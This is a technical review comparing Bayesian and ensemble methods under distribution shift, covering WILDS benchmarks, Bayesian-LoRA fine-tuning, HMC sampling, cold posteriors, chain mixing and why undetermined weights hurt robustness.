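Variational inference failed on the advertising data. Its Brier score was 0.512 at the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so a network that ignored its input and always predicted "no click" with near certainty would score about the same. Variational inference had coped best with heavily shifted MNIST digits. To use it on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to remove some standard parts of the network, change its activation function and tune the starting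 values carefully. They struggled to get it working on ImageNet at all. They warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not reflect the ranking on other datasets.

### Natural shifts and the signed calibration error

Noise added to a photograph is an imitation of what happens in use. The WILDS datasets contain shifts that arise in the applications themselves, and Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on six of them. Three are image classification tasks:

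- iWildCam asks which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the test photographs come from new locations.
- FMoW asks for the type of building or land use in a satellite image, and the test images come from different years.
- RxRx1 asks which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell has received, and the test images come from new experimental batches.

A fourth task, PovertyMap, is a regression task in which the network estimates the wealth of an area in Africa from satellite images. The remaining two use text. In CivilComments, the network decides whether a comment is toxic, and in Amazon it predicts the star rating of a product review by a reviewer not seen in training. In every task except PovertyMap, the network was pretrained on other data. Most of the main scores measure performance on the hard cases, such as the region or demographic group with the lowest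 accuracy.

Seligmann and colleagues used the signed ECE to check whether a method was overconfident or underconfident. It equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so it is negative for an overconfident network. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if half the predictions have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 80% accuracy, the signed ECE is zero while the ordinary ECE is 0.2. They found that cancellation rarely matters in practice, because most networks err in the same direction on nearly all their predictions.

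Their results on CIFAR-10 photographs at the heaviest level of distortion show why the sign is useful. The deep ensemble and MultiSWAG had similar ordinary ECEs, 0.075 and 0.082, but their signed errors were −0.075 and +0.082. A system that refers uncertain cases to a human would tend to refer too few of the deep ensemble's errors and too many of MultiSWAG's correct answers.

These were the results for five methods on three of the shifted datasets:

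| Method | FMoW, worst region: accuracy | FMoW, worst region: signed ECE | CivilComments, worst group: accuracy | CivilComments, worst group: signed ECE | Amazon, 10th-percentile reviewer: accuracy | Amazon, all reviewers: signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 31.0% | −0.526 | 42.0% | −0.353 | 45.3% | −0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 34.2% | −0.271 | 41.9% | −0.349 | 45.3% | −0.058 |
| SWAG | 30.8% | −0.500 | 44.8% | −0.184 | 43.6% | +0.031 |
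| MultiSWAG | 33.8% | −0.270 | 42.9% | −0.183 | 44.3% | +0.040 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 30.6% | −0.448 | 53.7% | −0.361 | 52.7% | −0.154 |

Among the convolutional networks used for images, ensembles of every kind did better than their single-mode counterparts. In the worst region of FMoW, the MAP estimate was 84% confident on average and right 31% of the time, while the deep ensemble was 61% confident and right 34% of the time. The ensemble roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy, but neither model was safe to rely on. The ensemble did much better on iWildCam, where accuracy rose from 71% to 75% and the signed error shrank from −0.140 to −0.015.

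Ensembling generally made predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. On undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, SWAG was somewhat underconfident, with a signed calibration error of +0.042, and MultiSWAG, an ensemble of SWAG models, increased the error to +0.099. On iWildCam, ensembling Laplace approximations changed the error from −0.052, which is overconfident, to +0.046, which is underconfident.

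The performance of variational inference again depended heavily on the task. Its last-layer version identified under 4% of treatments correctly on RxRx1, compared with 8% for the MAP estimate and 12% for the deep ensemble, but it was far more accurate than either on the two text tasks.

### Why text came out differently

Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on each task. Deep ensembles gained almost nothing here. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members all start from nearly the same weights and end in the same mode of the posterior. That can only be part of the explanation, because their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layers initialised differently, and worked well. Since both text tasks used DistilBERT, the failure may be specific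 to that model.

The reason variational inference did so well is also unclear. Seligmann and colleagues suggested that it might regularise the network less than MAP training does. Reducing the weight decay raised MAP accuracy on CivilComments, but not to the level of variational inference. They also suggested that treating only the last layer as uncertain might explain the advantage, but last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG were still much less accurate than variational inference on Amazon.

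A comparison with iVON, another variational method, casts some doubt on a Bayesian explanation. Both methods give each weight an independent Gaussian, but iVON uses a different training algorithm. On Amazon, its accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer was only 45.8%, close to the MAP estimate's 45.3%. The training algorithm therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of posterior.

The gain in accuracy did not bring better uncertainty estimates. On the worst CivilComments group, variational inference had a log-likelihood of −2.19, against −1.46 for the MAP estimate. It made fewer mistakes but was very confident about many of them. On Amazon, it was more than twice as overconfident as the MAP estimate. An ensemble of variational networks reduced the signed calibration error there from −0.154 to −0.105 and had the best log-likelihood of any method.

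On the worst-performing CivilComments group, SWAG was overconfident, though less so than the other single-mode methods. Over all comments it was underconfident, with a signed error of +0.152. Lowering its confidence everywhere would therefore improve calibration for that group but worsen it for the rest.

### A better network or a smaller loss

A method can score higher on shifted data simply because it produces a better network, one that was already ahead before the shift. Seligmann and colleagues report enough results on unshifted data to compare the two gains:

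| Dataset and measure | MAP: unshifted, shifted | Alternative: unshifted, shifted | Gain without shift | Gain with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1, accuracy | 10.5%, 8.3% | Deep ensemble: 15.6%, 12.2% | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Amazon, average accuracy | 67.8%, 65.5% | Last-layer variational inference: 73.0%, 69.5% | 5.2 points | 4.0 points |
| PovertyMap, correlation with true wealth | 0.673, 0.487 | Deep ensemble: 0.703, 0.520 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
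| CIFAR-10, accuracy at heaviest distortion | 92.5%, 68.9% | Deep ensemble: 94.4%, 73.3% | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |

On the three natural shifts, the alternative's lead over the MAP estimate was about as large before the shift as after it, or slightly larger. The PovertyMap differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The lead grew only on the artificially distorted photographs. Even there, the ensemble eliminated a smaller share of the MAP estimate's errors, about a seventh compared with about a quarter on clean photographs.

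Calibration followed a similar pattern. Moving to new experimental batches in RxRx1 increased overconfidence by 0.030 for the MAP estimate and 0.035 for the ensemble. Under the heaviest distortion of CIFAR-10, the signed calibration error worsened by 0.172 for the MAP estimate but only 0.078 for the ensemble.

The method that scores higher after the shift is still the better choice in practice, whatever the source of its advantage. But much of the apparent protection against shift is a general improvement in the network. If robustness means losing little performance when the data change, results on these natural shifts give little evidence that averaging provides it.

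### Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

Fine-tuning has since become the usual way to adapt large language models, and full Bayesian inference over billions of weights is out of reach. Recent methods therefore apply it to the small part that changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W_pretrained + (α/r) B A

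The scale α is fixed, and the rank r is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 9 means training about 74,000 values instead of nearly 17 million. Standard LoRA finds a single value for each entry of A and B, so it gives a MAP estimate of the correction.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes A and B random. For each, learned projections expand a separate 9-by-9 matrix of random values to the required size, and the method then adds some noise. It trains with a form of variational inference and averages its predictions over four random draws. The method adds about 0.4 million parameters to LoRA's 4.5 million. It takes about 1.2 times as long as LoRA to train and 2.8 times as long to make predictions.

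To test it under shift, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023, on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on ARC, which also contains science questions, and on four subject areas from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The ARC questions represent a small shift and the MMLU questions a larger one. The table gives the calibration error in percent:

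| Test questions | MAP | Temperature scaling | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (unshifted) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| MMLU engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| MMLU law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| MMLU health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

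Bayesian-LoRA was much better calibrated than the MAP estimate on every set. The Laplace approximation, which is also Bayesian but is applied after ordinary training, was better calibrated than Bayesian-LoRA on OBQA, both ARC sets and engineering, but worse on computer science, law and health. Lin and colleagues argue that a correction fitted after training becomes unreliable under a severe shift, while uncertainty learned during training remains more reliable. This fits the results on three of the four larger shifts. The exception is engineering, where Bayesian-LoRA was also less accurate than the MAP estimate, at 37.5% against 41.2%.

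One experiment supports the idea that the random weights produce the gain. Lin and colleagues shrank the spread of the posterior almost to zero and simplified its shape, which should turn the method back into standard LoRA. Accuracy on OBQA was then 77.8% and calibration error 9.8%, almost the same as with standard LoRA. The full method reached 81.6% accuracy and 5.7% calibration error. They ran this check only on unshifted questions, so it does not show what causes the results on MMLU.

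The MMLU results also don't isolate the effect of shift. Accuracy dropped from about 80% on OBQA to 38% on law, but law questions may be harder for this model regardless of the fine-tuning data. The results do show that confidence fell too little to match the drop in accuracy. If all of Bayesian-LoRA's calibration error on law is overconfidence, the model was about 54% confident on average and right 38% of the time.

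Lin and colleagues did not include a deep ensemble in their comparison under shift. They included an ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run, which tends to contain less varied networks than a deep ensemble. The DistilBERT results suggest that a deep ensemble might not have helped much, but DistilBERT is a far smaller model.

### How far the results can be trusted

A comparison is weaker evidence for a method if the method's inventors helped run it. Lakshminarayanan, one of the inventors of deep ensembles, co-wrote the 2019 study in which they did best. Seligmann and colleagues had no inference method of their own to promote, so their similar finding for convolutional networks counts for more. Lin and colleagues were testing their own method.

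In *Walking on the Fiber*, Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025) propose a new way to sample weights around those of a trained network. Their method moves the weights of copies of the network in random directions, trains each copy further to restore a good fit, and learns a compact description of the weights found along the way. They tested it under shift on rotated MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with fifteen kinds of corruption, much the same tests as in 2019. The method was competitive for rotations up to 30 degrees and for some of the corruptions.

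The baselines that Reichlin and colleagues compared with their own method performed surprisingly poorly. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, they report a log-likelihood of −2.29 for a Laplace approximation, only slightly better than the −2.30 from assigning 10% to each of the ten classes. Their deep ensemble scored −1.55 and their own method −0.70. Seligmann and colleagues, using a smaller network, obtained −0.30 from a single MAP estimate and −0.17 from a deep ensemble. Reichlin and colleagues suggest that differences in training and network size explain the low scores of the Laplace methods. Whatever the cause, a new method that beats such baselines may still be worse than a well-trained ordinary network.

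Artificial shifts let the experimenter control the strength of the shift and usually know the correct labels. But rotating a digit far enough can make it look like a different digit, so the correct label is no longer clear from the image.

Results on natural shifts can also be misleading. Seligmann and colleagues tested networks on Camelyon17, a set of medical images, and found that they lost a lot of accuracy on the shifted test data. The main cause was batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using averages stored during training. Recomputing the averages from each batch of test images eliminated the loss. They left the dataset out of their main comparison because differences between methods on it would have provided little evidence about Bayesian inference. A practitioner with the same problem would also need much less computation to change the normalisation than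 to use an ensemble.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Lin and colleagues used the same fixed settings for all methods in their main comparison, which may suit some better than others. In that comparison, the calibration errors of Bayesian-LoRA and the two Laplace variants were within two percentage points of each other on WinoGrande-M, an unshifted benchmark. When Lin and colleagues later tuned Bayesian-LoRA's learning rate and weight decay, its calibration error on WinoGrande-M rose from 3.0% to 7.9%, while its accuracy rose by two points. On the smaller version of the benchmark, tuning reduced the calibration error from 4.9% to 2.7%.

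The data used for tuning also matter. Ovadia and colleagues tuned on held-out data from the training distribution, while Seligmann and colleagues also used shifted validation data where WILDS supplied them, though never the test data. A developer who does not know what shift to expect cannot tune on shifted data, and might get worse results from the same methods.

Small differences in scores are especially uncertain. For several tasks, Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks and formed ensembles of five by leaving out a different one each time. Any two of these ensembles share four members, so they resemble each other more than independent ensembles would, and the reported margins of error are probably too narrow. Lin and colleagues' Laplace scores show no variation on the shifted questions, which suggests that they come from a single run.

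Implementation choices also affect how well a benchmark represents a method. Daxberger and colleagues recommend a linearised prediction rule for the Laplace approximation. Seligmann and colleagues instead sampled weights directly, for consistency with the other methods. Their accuracy in the worst FMoW region was about 21%, ten points below the MAP estimate, and taking 1,000 samples instead of 10 raised it only to 24%. They attribute the low accuracy to the approximation itself, but the linearised rule might have done better.

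Some of the variational results are further from Bayesian inference than the name suggests. Variational inference chooses the distribution q that maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − λ KL(q ‖ p)

The first term rewards fit to the training data. The second penalises distance from the prior p, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Approximating the posterior requires λ = 1. Seligmann and colleagues used λ = 0.2 for their main variational method on CIFAR-10 and PovertyMap, which improved the predictions significantly on PovertyMap. Dividing the expression by 0.2 does not change which q is best, but it multiplies the log-likelihood by five. The target is then the posterior that would result from counting every training example five times, which is narrower than the actual posterior. A good score for such a method is therefore evidence for the adjusted procedure, but little evidence of how the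 actual posterior would perform.

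## What near-exact sampling of the posterior found

The benchmarks tested only approximations of the posterior. Two studies from 2021 sampled it much more accurately, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that the near-exact Bayesian average beat a deep ensemble on ordinary test images but often did worse than a single network on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues followed up with smaller networks.

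### How HMC draws a sample

HMC treats the weights w as the position of a particle and gives the particle a momentum m, with one component for each weight. Write

f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w)

for the logarithm of the posterior density, leaving out a constant. The particle has potential energy −f(w), so the low ground is where the posterior density is high, and it has kinetic energy ½‖m‖². HMC then repeats three steps:

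1. Draw a new momentum at random from a standard Gaussian.
2. Let the particle move for a fixed time. The computer does this in many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ, each consisting of the updates m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w) again.
3. Accept the end point (w′, m′) with probability min{1, exp(f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²)}. Otherwise, keep the old weights and count them a second time.

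Unlike ordinary training, which only moves downhill, the random momentum also carries the particle uphill. Over a long run, the particle therefore spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The acceptance rule corrects for the error from simulating the motion in finite steps. A frictionless particle keeps its total energy, so with infinitely small steps HMC would accept every end point. If finite steps raise the total energy by 0.5, HMC accepts the end point with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. SGLD and its relatives usually skip this correction.

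The particle has to travel far enough for each sample to differ from the last. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a travel time of πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a round Gaussian of that width, the particle would complete a quarter of an oscillation in this time, and the new sample would be independent of the old one. Their prior had variance 1/5, so α was about 0.447 and the travel time about 0.702. With a step size of 0.00001, this gives the 70,248 steps per sample. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but in a shorter test, a step size five times as large cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 46%.

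Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers. They replaced its batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training image depend on the other images in the batch, and used a smooth activation function. They also left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, because it has no clear meaning as a likelihood. They trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which gave each of the 512 processors 80 images. They ran HMC three times, starting from different random weights. From each run, or chain, they discarded the first 50 samples and kept the next 240, for a total of 720 networks. Each sample took about an hour.

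### Clean, corrupted and foreign images

The table compares HMC with a single conventionally trained network, a deep ensemble of 50 networks and several approximations. CIFAR-10-C accuracy is an average over 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Agreement is the share of images that a method labels the same way as HMC. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two combined.

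| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy | CIFAR-10: agreement with HMC | CIFAR-10-C: agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% | 72.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% | 78.0% |
| SGLD with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% | 92.0% | 79.0% |
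| The same, with cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| The same, with steps also scaled per weight | 87.5% | 73.4% | 91.0% | 79.7% |

HMC was six percentage points more accurate than the single network on clean photographs, but the two were level on corrupted ones. Averaged over all intensities, they differed by 0.1 points, much less than the variation between runs. At high intensities, the single network was ahead. The deep ensemble was about six points better than either. Corruption reduced HMC's accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 12.4 for the single network and 10.5 for SGLD. HMC was therefore the least robust method in the table, whether robustness means a small drop in accuracy or high accuracy under corruption.

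Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that gains from Bayesian methods on corrupted data "may be a sign of poor posterior approximation". If so, the benchmark results support the approximations but not the argument that motivated them. The table gives their suggestion some support. Of its four stochastic-gradient samplers, the two that agreed most with HMC on corrupted images were also the two least accurate there. But accuracy did not closely follow agreement with HMC, since the deep ensemble agreed with HMC about as often as the last sampler in the table and was 3.6 points more accurate. On clean images, that sampler agreed with HMC less often than the other three.

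Detecting foreign images went better. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used the highest predicted probability as the signal and compared HMC with a deep ensemble and with two methods designed for detection, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. CIFAR-100 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10 but of other classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. The figures are AUROCs:

| Foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
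|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC's lead over the ensemble is negligible on CIFAR-100 and small on SVHN. Anyone who mainly needs to detect inputs as different from the training data as house numbers would do far better with either specialised method, and both need much less compute than HMC.

To see why corruption reduced accuracy so much, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST digits and added random noise to the test images. At a high noise level, the conventionally trained network classified nearly 60% of digits correctly, compared with about 20% for an individual HMC sample. They attribute this to HMC samples fitting the training data less closely than a trained network does. That is expected of a posterior over many weights, because far more weight settings lie some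 distance from a peak than close to it. Averaging their predictions more than compensates for the weakness of individual samples on clean images, but the samples are so much worse on noisy images that averaging can't make up the difference.

### Which shifts did the damage

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues report the widest gap for the "pixelate" corruption, which lowers an image's resolution. At the highest intensity, the Bayesian average of the ResNet-20 classified 44% of the photographs correctly, and the MAP estimate 69%. They note that methods with higher accuracy on ordinary data are usually more accurate under shift as well, but here the Bayesian average was less accurate than the MAP estimate despite being more accurate on ordinary data.

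Their own experiments used networks small enough to sample on eight processors in one and a half to three hours. On MNIST they trained a fully connected network and a small convolutional one, and on CIFAR-10 only a convolutional one. Each HMC run was a single chain of 100 samples, of which they discarded the first ten. These were the accuracies of the fully connected network on MNIST digits, with mean-field variational inference for comparison:

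| Test images | MAP | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

HMC, the MAP estimate and variational inference performed almost equally well on unaltered digits. HMC did much worse than the MAP estimate on the noise and brightness corruptions, and matched it on stripes. Variational inference approximates the posterior much more crudely than HMC, but it did at least as well on all six corruptions.

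The convolutional network gave a starker result. With one of the two priors the researchers tried, HMC did no better than guessing on digits with changed brightness or added fog, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. HMC was most competitive on geometric changes, such as rotating, shearing, scaling or moving the digits. On CIFAR-10-C, HMC did worst on noise of every kind, and it did worse than the MAP estimate on most corruptions. The larger ResNet-20 was most vulnerable to noise and blur. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attribute this pattern to weights that the training data leave undetermined, which affect the predictions under noise but mostly not under geometric changes.

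The problem also appeared on undamaged images from a new domain. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the MNIST networks on photographed house numbers, cropped and converted to greyscale. The convolutional Bayesian network was nearly 20 points less accurate than both the MAP estimate and the deep ensemble, but with fully connected networks the three methods performed about equally. They also tested the CIFAR-10 network on STL-10, a separate collection of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. There the Bayesian average beat the MAP estimate but was still well behind the ensemble. Whether the Bayesian average does worse than a single network in a new domain therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

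Low accuracy would matter less if confidence fell with it. On CIFAR-10-C, the small Bayesian network had better calibration and log-likelihood than the MAP estimate on average. But under heavy corruption, the deep ensemble was much better than the Bayesian network on both measures, and the MAP estimate was also much better on pixelated images and one kind of noise. For the ResNet-20, HMC had a slightly worse average log-likelihood than the single network at the highest corruption intensity. A system that refers uncertain cases therefore couldn't rely on HMC's confidence to make up for the extra errors.

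Changing the shape of the prior helped only for some shifts. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tried several priors that make very large weights more likely than a Gaussian does. One of these, the Student-t prior, matched or beat the MAP estimate on geometric changes to MNIST digits, but no standard prior prevented the losses on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

Bayesian networks also did badly with very little training data, even without a shift. With 50 MNIST training digits, the MAP estimate reached 66.4% accuracy and HMC 53.4%. With 100 digits the figures were 74.3% and 65.4%, and with 1,000 the two methods did equally well. This fits poorly with the usual argument for Bayesian methods, since uncertainty about which network is right is greatest when the training set is small.

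### Cold posteriors

One possible remedy is to sharpen the posterior. Instead of sampling from p(w | D), one samples from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and below 1 it is a "cold" posterior. At T = 0.1, for example, a weight setting with twice the density of another counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. As T approaches zero, all the probability gathers at the setting of highest density, so a cold posterior lies between the Bayesian average and the MAP estimate.

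The idea was already controversial for data without any shift. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained in the usual way, and that cooling it improved the predictions considerably. They questioned the value of more accurate approximations if the true posterior is poor. Yao, in the blog post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, doubted that their sampler had reached the true posterior, because it left out the acceptance step.

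The HMC results contradict Wenzel and colleagues' finding. With the same type of ResNet-20, and with a text classifier for film reviews, HMC at T = 1 beat both a single network and a deep ensemble. On the reviews, no other temperature that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tried gave better accuracy or log-likelihood. To find the source of the disagreement, they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without data augmentation:

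| Normalisation | Data augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Batch normalisation | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Filter response normalisation | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling helped networks trained with augmentation and hurt those trained without it, whichever normalisation they used. An intuitive reason is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each photograph, while the posterior formula counts each photograph only once. More data should make the posterior narrower, and lowering the temperature does that. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation. But the most accurate combination in their table uses both augmentation and cooling, so the effect still matters to most people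 who train image classifiers, since they augment their data.

Augmentation is not the only possible cause of the cold posterior effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with each of these three factors on its own. Curation means selecting images whose labels are clear, which makes the labels more reliable than the likelihood assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes the conditions that produce the effect as hard to pinpoint. The HMC study shows that a Bayesian network can predict well without cooling, but it does not show that augmentation causes every cold posterior effect.

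The two HMC studies differ on how much cooling helps under shift. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.001 closed the gap to the conventionally trained network on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, the only shift on which they tried cooling. They expected it to help on CIFAR-10-C too. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this, mainly at a temperature of 0.01, and found that cooling again helped with noise on both datasets. But on MNIST it worsened the results for brightness and stripes and didn't significantly improve the average, and on CIFAR-10-C the overall gain was marginal. Cooling also significantly reduced performance on clean CIFAR-10 images.

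### Did the chains cover the posterior?

These results count against the posterior only if HMC sampled from it. No test can rule out that every chain missed a large region. Yao predicted in 2020 that HMC "would hardly mix" in a ResNet, meaning that a chain would stay in one part of the posterior instead of moving through all of it.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked mixing with R-hat, a standard statistic that compares the variance across all chains with the variance within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains have the same distribution. For two long chains, a value of 1.1 means that their averages differ by a little over a third of the standard deviation within a chain. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and 98% on the film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling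 from different distributions over the weights. The researchers conceded this and argued that mixing in the predictions matters more, because the purpose of averaging the samples is to make predictions.

That answer is reasonable for ordinary test images, but may not hold for shifted ones. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues reanalysed the published samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022). All three chains gave the same label to 90% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images, but to fewer than 60% of the images under some corruptions. To see how much of this disagreement came from the limited number of samples, they drew new sets at random from the first chain. These sets agreed on more than 94% of the images in every case. Each chain had therefore settled on its own predictions for many corrupted images, and a fourth chain would probably have added new ones. Sharma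 and colleagues conclude that the chains do not faithfully represent the Bayesian average.

This is the best evidence against calling the samples near-exact under shift. More chains might raise accuracy on corrupted images, just as adding members improves a deep ensemble. But the average over all 720 samples from the three chains was still less accurate than a single network under most corruptions, so more chains would have to raise accuracy a good deal to reverse the result. The objection applies more strongly to the follow-up experiments, which used one chain each. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked whether a longer run would help. Going from 100 to 1,200 samples raised the accuracy of the fully connected MNIST network from 22.3% to 23.4% under changed brightness and from 34.8% to 38.0% with an added stripe. The number of samples therefore does not explain the poor results, but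 this check did not test whether more chains would help.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in smaller networks, which are easier to sample. They trained the networks on regression problems, then sampled a growing share of the weights with eight HMC chains and kept the rest at their MAP values. To test the networks under shift, they ordered the data by one input feature and held out the middle tenth. As they sampled more weights, performance on this held-out data improved at first and then got worse, so sampling every weight lost some of the earlier gain. On randomly chosen test data, performance improved and then levelled off.

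Lucius Bushnaq raises a more basic objection in the forum post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. Bushnaq argues that good mixing in the predictions is not enough, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. Simple functions, which tend to generalise well, correspond to far larger regions of weight space than complicated ones. If the chains jump quickly between regions instead of spending more time in the large ones, they will oversample solutions that generalise poorly. Bushnaq takes the result as a sign that something went wrong, because correct Bayesian updating should not perform worse than ordinary training.

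The poor mixing in some weights leaves room for an error of this kind, and the chains could agree with each other while all having the same bias. But Bushnaq describes the HMC networks as generalising worse than conventionally trained ones, which overlooks their six-point lead on clean test images. Chains that favoured poor solutions ought to have done badly on those images too. Rapid movement between regions is not a problem in itself, since HMC's acceptance rule preserves the correct proportions. The danger is a chain that cannot get from one region to another. The claim that Bayesian updating cannot lose also assumes a prior that matches the world, and the usual Gaussian prior over weights may not.

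A recent sampler produces predictions almost as varied as HMC's with much less computation. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, write each weight matrix as a product of several matrices during sampling, which lets the sampler take larger moves, and multiply them together for prediction. When the sampler started from a point on one of the published HMC chains, ten of its samples differed in their predictions almost as much as ten HMC samples did, and about twice as much as samples from a standard sampler.

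Kim and colleagues also ran their method from random starts, using the same kind of ResNet-20, and compared it with the standard version of the sampler:

| Test images | Standard sampler: error | Expanded sampler: error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected photographs) | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| STL-10 | 30.6% | 28.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 29.2% | 28.7% |

The more varied samples still did better on new photographs, but on corrupted ones they gained only half a point, less than the variation between runs. This is weak support for the 2021 finding that better exploration of the posterior does little for corrupted images. Kim and colleagues did not test HMC, a MAP estimate or a deep ensemble on the shifted images, so their experiments do not repeat or overturn the main comparison.

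The strongest reply to doubts about the chains is a proof by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues that, under the usual independent priors, the exact posterior leaves certain weights as random as they were before training, while the MAP estimate sets them to zero. Even perfect sampling would therefore reproduce this source of instability. The proof does not show how much this reduces accuracy on a particular corruption, so imperfect sampling could still account for part of the measured gap.

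## Weights the training data leave undetermined, and priors that restrain them

In MNIST, some pixels near the edge of the image are black in every training example. A Bayesian network learns nothing about the weights attached to these pixels, while ordinary training sets them close to zero. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov et al.) attributes the poor results of near-exact sampling to this difference and to more general versions of it.

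### Always-black pixels

A neuron in the first layer of a fully connected network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies the activation function φ:

z = φ(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_m w_m + b)

Suppose x₁ has intensity zero in every training image. The term x₁w₁ is then zero whatever the value of w₁, so w₁ has no effect on the likelihood. Write W′ for all the other weights. If the prior makes w₁ independent of W′, Bayes' rule gives

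p(w₁, W′ | D) = [p(D | W′) p(W′) / Z] × p(w₁)

where Z is a constant. The part in brackets is the posterior of the other weights, and the last factor is the prior of w₁. The posterior of w₁ is therefore exactly its prior, however many training images there are. This is Lemma 1 of the paper. To find the MAP estimate, one maximises the same expression, which puts w₁ where its prior density is highest. For the usual Gaussian prior, that is zero.

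Suppose that 100 pixels were always black in training and that noise at test time gives them random intensities with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in Izmailov and colleagues' main experiments. Each product of a noisy pixel and its weight then has mean zero and variance 0.1² × 1² = 0.01. The sum of 100 such products has variance 1, so the noise disturbs the neuron's input with a standard deviation of 1. In the MAP network all 100 weights are zero, so noise in these pixels does not affect the neuron's input.

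Real training only approximates the MAP estimate. The training images don't affect the weight of a black pixel, so only weight decay shrinks it. Without weight decay, it would stay at its random starting value. Izmailov and colleagues found that networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, because the starting values are usually small. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −b and b and used no weight decay, smaller values of b gave better accuracy under most corruptions. With b = 1, the largest value they tried, the disturbance in the example would have a standard deviation of 5.8. A single network is therefore robust to this kind of noise only if its training keeps the irrelevant weights small.

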